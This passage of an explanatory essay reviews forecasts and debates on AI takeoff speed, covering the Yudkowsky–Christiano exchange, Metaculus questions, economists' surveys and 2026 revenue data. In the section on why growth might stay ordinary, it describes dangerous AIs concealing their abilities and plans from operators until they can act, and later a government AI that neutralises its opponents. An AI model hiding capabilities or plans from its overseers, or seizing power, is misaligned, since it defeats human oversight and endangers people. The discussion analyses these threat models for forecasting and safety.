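MacAskill's side and Moll's side bet on explosive growth at odds of four to one, so MacAskill's side breaks even if its probability of winning is 20%. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the probability is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, so 20% is neither side's forecast. Barnett's bet with Caplan has the same odds. Based on the original share values, Barnett would lose $125 on average if Metaculus' 15% is right and gain $625 if Manifold's 45% is right.

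World output is very unlikely to grow 30% in a year without a 15% rise in US output per head, so the MacAskill–Moll bet should be much easier to win than a bet on 30% world growth. If 20% is about right for the MacAskill–Moll bet, Manifold's 25% probability of a 30% year before 2035 looks high, unless the extra year before Manifold's deadline matters a great deal. Opinion could also have changed between that market price and the bet, which were more than a year apart.

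### What economists expect

Most economists give far lower forecasts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with proven records and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people about eight hours on average. The median forecasts for average US economic growth were 2.4–2.5% a year for 2025–29 and 2.5–3.0% for 2045–49, depending on the group.

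The researchers also asked what would happen under "rapid" AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. If it came true, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in 2045–49, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Every group's median was far below 30%. Economists mostly explained their forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and political trouble.

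A five-year average could hide a single explosive year, but not easily, because one year of 30% growth and four of 3% would average 7.9%. Under rapid progress, the median economist gave only a 10% chance that growth would average above 7.0% in 2045–49. For AI experts, the growth rate given the same 10% chance of being exceeded was 9.3%, which leaves more room for one such year but not for two. An explosion between 2030 and 2044 could fall outside the survey's two periods. Still, these answers are hard to reconcile with the 58% on question 3477. They are much closer to the 6.0% growth that Metaculus users expect five years after AGI.

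Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have relied too much on past growth because the survey displayed historical data prominently. The rapid scenario also sets only a minimum level of AI capability in 2030. A respondent could picture AI that is slightly better than people at most jobs, whereas the argument for explosive growth depends on AI workers that can multiply without limit.

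In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham compared views on AI and growth and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues quote him but drew the opposite conclusion from the survey. About 79% of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from individuals' own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and 16% came from differences between economists considering the same scenario. Differences over which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3%.

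People who chose the same scenario may still have imagined different AI systems, in which case some disagreement about AI would look like disagreement about economics. But a separate expert panel in February 2026 supports Karger and colleagues. Its members thought rapid progress more likely than the original participants did, yet made similar growth forecasts. Faster AI progress alone may therefore not persuade economists to accept the forecasts on Metaculus, at least until it raises measured growth.

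## What the questions have done in the takeoff debate

Three and a half years after Question 736 was posted, the two sides argued at length about the prediction behind it. In September 2021 Yudkowsky replied to "Takeoff Speeds" passage by passage in an online chat, then discussed it with Christiano. Yudkowsky thought a test based on economic output did not capture his view, in which growth stays ordinary until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

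### Why growth might stay ordinary until the end

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for this in Yudkowsky and Christiano. One was that bureaucracy and legal restrictions, rather than a lack of inventions, often hold the economy back. If an AI designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, people would get it hardly any sooner, because most of the wait is bureaucratic. Countries could already raise output enormously by opening their borders and building more houses, but they mostly forbid it. Yudkowsky expected them to forbid AIs from building houses too, though such rules would not stop an AI capable of killing everyone.

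Dangerous AIs might also hide their abilities. An AI that could conceal 95% of its plans from its operators would wait, because they might still catch it. An AI that could conceal everything would act. The second might be only slightly more capable, but the first would leave no trace in the growth figures.

Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average but grows if each produces 1.001. A small increase in an AI's ability to improve itself might make a similarly large difference.

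Christiano answered that AI should be progressing at about the same speed as people when it overtakes them. At some point, he argued, AI will make the whole field of AI research twice as productive, and the next doubling might then take six months and the one after that three. He asked why AI would overtake humans only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than as soon as its progress was as fast as theirs. But he thought a very abrupt takeoff would be likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then changed their minds.

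Yudkowsky called Christiano's forecast "the Prophecy" and complained that its early signs could appear without its conclusion coming true. For example, the AI field might start to feel crazy, and the world might end less than four years later, before output had doubled. Christiano agreed that his prediction would then have failed, but said that by "crazy" he meant much more than nervous researchers. He expected a massive expansion of chip production, trillions of dollars of annual investment in AI, and probably trillions in AI revenue too. Yudkowsky thought his own model more or less ruled this out. This disagreement was more useful than the one about doublings, because company accounts could help settle it before any takeoff was over.

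### Scoring the debate

In 2022 Scott Alexander summarised the argument in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and used question 736 to judge who had won. The community prediction was 69%, about four points lower than before the debate. Alexander's verdict was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", meaning that most forecasters still agreed with Christiano but Yudkowsky had persuaded some of them.

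A four-point fall is weak evidence of that. A few new forecasters could have caused it. Even if every forecaster had moved from 73% to 69%, they would have judged what was said in the debate to be only about 1.2 times as likely if Christiano was wrong as if he was right. The debate also contained hardly any new data, so the fall could at most measure how persuasive the arguments were.

Alexander also cited a survey by Rafael Harth, in which people placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). The median moved from 5 to 7. Alexander called the results similar. Both moved toward Yudkowsky, but Harth's median ended on Yudkowsky's side, while Metaculus forecasters stayed on Christiano's. One explanation is that the survey was about whose view people found more convincing, while question 736 is about output. Someone who came to expect sudden extinction might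 move a long way on Harth's scale but have no good way to express that expectation on question 736.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. As Alexander put it, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone dies, and "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Three months later they agreed on a bet about when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did, but the result would be little evidence about economic output.

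An earlier attempt to collect opinions contained a wording error. In November 2020, a LessWrong post invited readers to estimate the probability that "world GDP growth" would double over four years before it doubled over one, but its author had meant GDP itself. Growth doubles when it rises from 0.5% to 1%, as a commenter pointed out, so an ordinary recovery could satisfy the question. The author added corrected questions but left the old ones in place because people had already answered them.

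The same poll also covered the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, first overall, then given a slow takeoff, and then given a fast one. A reader noticed that these answers constrain each other:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | slow) × P(slow) + P(catastrophe | fast) × P(fast)

The reader first guessed that the risk in a fast takeoff was 41%, but the other three answers implied 47.6%. This is a good check, but it works only if every future has either a slow or a fast takeoff. Another commenter thought that AI might well kill everyone before output had doubled over either period. The equation would then need a third term for that outcome, which for Yudkowsky would be the largest.

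### What the participants themselves believed

Individuals' odds are easier to interpret than the community prediction if their definitions are clear, which was not always the case.

| Whose odds | When | Definition | Chance of a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2018, and again around 2021 | World output | 30% |
| Christiano | 2023 | World output | 40–50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Around 2021 | Intuitive | 70% |
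| Daniel Kokotajlo | Around 2021 | World output | 85% |
| Yudkowsky, as another person guessed | Around 2021 | Unclear | 80% |

Yudkowsky did not supply the figure in the last row. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he thought Yudkowsky would consider a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling "far less than 30% likely". Yudkowsky replied "Affirmed". A participant then guessed that Yudkowsky would give 5% to a soft takeoff, 80% to a hard one and 15% to something else.

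Bensinger argued that a slow takeoff needs many things to go right. AI has to become capable of doubling the economy before the world ends, and must then take more than four years to reach superintelligence. Companies have to choose to build that intermediate AI and apply it across the economy, and regulators have to let them. If there were six such conditions, each with an independent 70% chance, the probability of a slow takeoff would be only 12%. The conditions are unlikely to be independent, though, because slow AI progress would leave more time to meet the others, and a government that wants growth might also speed up permits. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, cited Bensinger's reasons for going up to 85% on the output definition.

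Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff, by his own criterion, rose by 10 to 20 points, but he moved further from Yudkowsky on the question they had actually been arguing about. Around 2021 he gave 10–20% to the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagined. By 2023 he gave less than 10% to the most abrupt scenarios, and nearly all his probability of a fast takeoff was on worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow.

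### How steady progress can fall on either side

Christiano's simple model, from the comments on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, adds AI output to human output. It gives more exact figures if human output also grows by 3% a year. If AI output triples each year, and people produce one unit and AI produces *a* units at the start of the first one-year doubling, then the total a year later is 1.03 + 3*a*. Setting this equal to twice the starting total, 2(1 + *a*), gives *a* = 0.97. Four years before the doubling began, people produced 0.89 units and AI produced 0.97/81, or 0.012. The total therefore rose 2.2-fold over those four years, from 0.90 to 1.97, so takeoff is slow.

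If AI output quadruples each year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only 0.485 units. By then, total output has risen from 0.89 to 1.485 units over four years. This is about a 1.7-fold increase, less than a doubling, so takeoff is fast.

| Year | World growth if AI output triples yearly | World growth if AI output quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the doubling starts | 5.6% | 3.6% |
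| Three years before | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Two years before | 23.2% | 12.3% |
| One year before | 52.2% | 36.0% |
| The doubling itself | 100% | 100% |

In both columns AI output grows at a constant rate, with no breakthrough or sudden jump. Takeoff counts as fast when that growth exceeds about 3.2-fold a year. The quadrupling case is therefore fast, even though it includes a year of 36% economic growth, which never happens in Yudkowsky's world because growth there stays within its normal range. Question 736 could resolve No in either case.

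Christiano thought in 2023 that the economic output of general AI systems was already growing more than threefold a year, which in this model points to a fast takeoff. But the model leaves out complementarity, meaning that people and AI can produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. If AI can write a report but a person has to run the project, AI raises output while it is still quite weak, and the work that only people can do limits the surge later. Both effects make a four-year doubling more likely to come first. AI that learns to do short tasks long before long ones would create a lot of complementarity, and Christiano gave about a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter thought complementarity was low enough to ignore. Neither offered an estimate from data, so we know from the model which quantity matters, but not which side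 of 3.2 the real economy will be on.

### Is output the right thing to measure?

Kokotajlo raised a more basic objection in December 2020. He argued that what matters for safety is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but from different abilities and after different delays, so there is little reason to expect them to arrive together.

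He thought the point of no return would probably come before the world economy accelerated. To accelerate the economy, AI has to be cheaper than workers in many jobs, and companies have to design products and build factories. A single AI that costs $1 million a day to run could do none of that, but it might be a very good adviser to a political faction. If developers wrongly believed their AI was safe, it might only have to help them keep ignoring critics who said otherwise, without conquering anything. Other possibilities included persuasion tools that ruin public debate and governments that keep their best AI secret instead of selling it.

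Kokotajlo proposed defining a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: smaller accidents that people can learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread concern about risk, several leading developers, and a world already changing quickly. He then described two futures in which takeoff would count as slow under his definition or Christiano's, but not both.

In the first, companies take years to deploy new technology. Weaker AI has already made everyone worried, and there have been many accidents, so takeoff is slow in Kokotajlo's sense. But because deployment takes so long, powerful AI arrives before the earlier inventions have affected growth. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion.

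In the second, a government commandeers a country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, and the point of no return passes with little warning. But the AI is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers and has to work around restrictions, so output doubles over four years before it doubles over one. Question 736 would resolve Yes, even though people would not have had the time to prepare that they had hoped for.

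Kokotajlo used European colonialism as his historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world growth did not really take off until around 1850. Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. In the figures he used, Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, already fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Spain's growth sped up much less. Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported his case less than he had thought, but kept his main conclusion. He reported that in a later conversation Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because companies would be able to develop AI products far faster than earlier products.

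The argument from separate causes seems to show that the criterion is an unreliable guide to danger, but it doesn't show that the point of no return will come first. That depends on how quickly companies deploy AI compared with how quickly an AI could gain power, and a list of scenarios can't settle it.

Even if growth is what matters, it is hard to measure. Real output depends on prices, and a LessWrong user pointed out that a fixed basket of goods can hide enormous changes. Suppose AI can make half of a $100 basket and the price of the other half stays the same. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55 and the same spending buys 82% more. If AI makes its half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50 and the same spending buys about 100% more. Statisticians update their baskets, so the effect on real figures would be less simple, but goods that AI cannot make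 cheaper would still limit measured growth. Christiano granted that some reasonable measures of output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending largely on how they valued AI research.

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* adds that regulation could keep AI out of housing and medicine even if researchers could use very capable AI for safety work. The researchers would then have much of the benefit of a slow takeoff without the GDP growth used to define one.

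The term "slow takeoff" has also caused confusion. Christiano claimed that a slow takeoff brings earlier effects, which Yudkowsky called disingenuous. The effects come earlier relative to superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the effects may also come at a later date. Davidson disliked the term for a different reason. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes his forecast, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. This is gradual, but few people would call it slow. One suggested replacement is "economic" and "atomic" takeoff, where "atomic" means that AI does something physically drastic before it has much effect on the economy. These terms describe the disagreement between Christiano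 and Yudkowsky better than "slow" and "fast" do.

### Faster AI progress and 3% growth

AI has improved greatly since 2021, while world growth has stayed close to its usual rate. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (November 2025) compares economic growth with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By then, the best public models could handle tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

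World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts 3.4% for 2027. It treats AI so far mainly as a boost to demand, through spending on chips and data centres, and leaves open whether AI will raise productivity.

These figures are consistent with Christiano's view, since growth in the tripling case above is only 3.3% six years before the one-year doubling starts. But they make a slow takeoff harder to fit into this decade. If the IMF's forecasts are right, output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2028 and 2029 to double over the four years from the start of 2026. People who expect superintelligence before 2030 should therefore mostly expect a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's criterion, or one that ends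 without a measured doubling. This inference doesn't apply to people who expect superintelligence in the late 2030s.

Flat economic output is also poor evidence that AI itself will advance in sudden jumps. A comment on *Heretical Thoughts on AI* points out that weak growth is evidence against a slow takeoff with economic consequences, but not against gradual progress with few economic consequences.

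AI revenue gives Christiano better support. In 2023 he argued that believers in a fast takeoff should have been unsure how large the AI industry would get before it happened, perhaps spreading their probability evenly, by order of magnitude, from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. Revenue of $1 billion would rule out a third of that range, so someone who began at 50% on a slow takeoff should move to 60%. At $100 billion, they should be at 75%. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is an annual rate of $68 billion, which would put the same person at about 73%.

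Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, rejected this calculation. He expected truly general AI to need different methods from today's language models, so he thought his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about how much those models would earn. Christiano answered that it did, because takeoff would not be fast if today's kind of AI transformed the world first. That seems right, but Byrnes could accept it and still expect the industry to level off at, say, $1 trillion. The size of the update also depends on the even spread across orders of magnitude, which was Christiano's choice.

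AI companies' revenue growth, by contrast, points to a fast takeoff. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold and Anthropic's about ninefold. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's growth had slowed to 47% a quarter, which is still more than fourfold a year. If AI output kept growing at such rates until it rivalled human output, the simple model would give a fast takeoff. But revenue is only a rough proxy for what AI adds to output, and the industry is still tiny compared with the world economy. At $100 billion a year, it would need about five more years of quadrupling to reach $100 trillion, and few industries sustain anything close to that pace.

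Yudkowsky predicted that output would stay on trend while AI improved, and so far it has. But economists who expect no catastrophe predicted much the same. Charles Jones, for example, accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects only a modest effect on economic growth in the medium term (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Growth of 3.1% in 2026 is consistent with both his view and Yudkowsky's.
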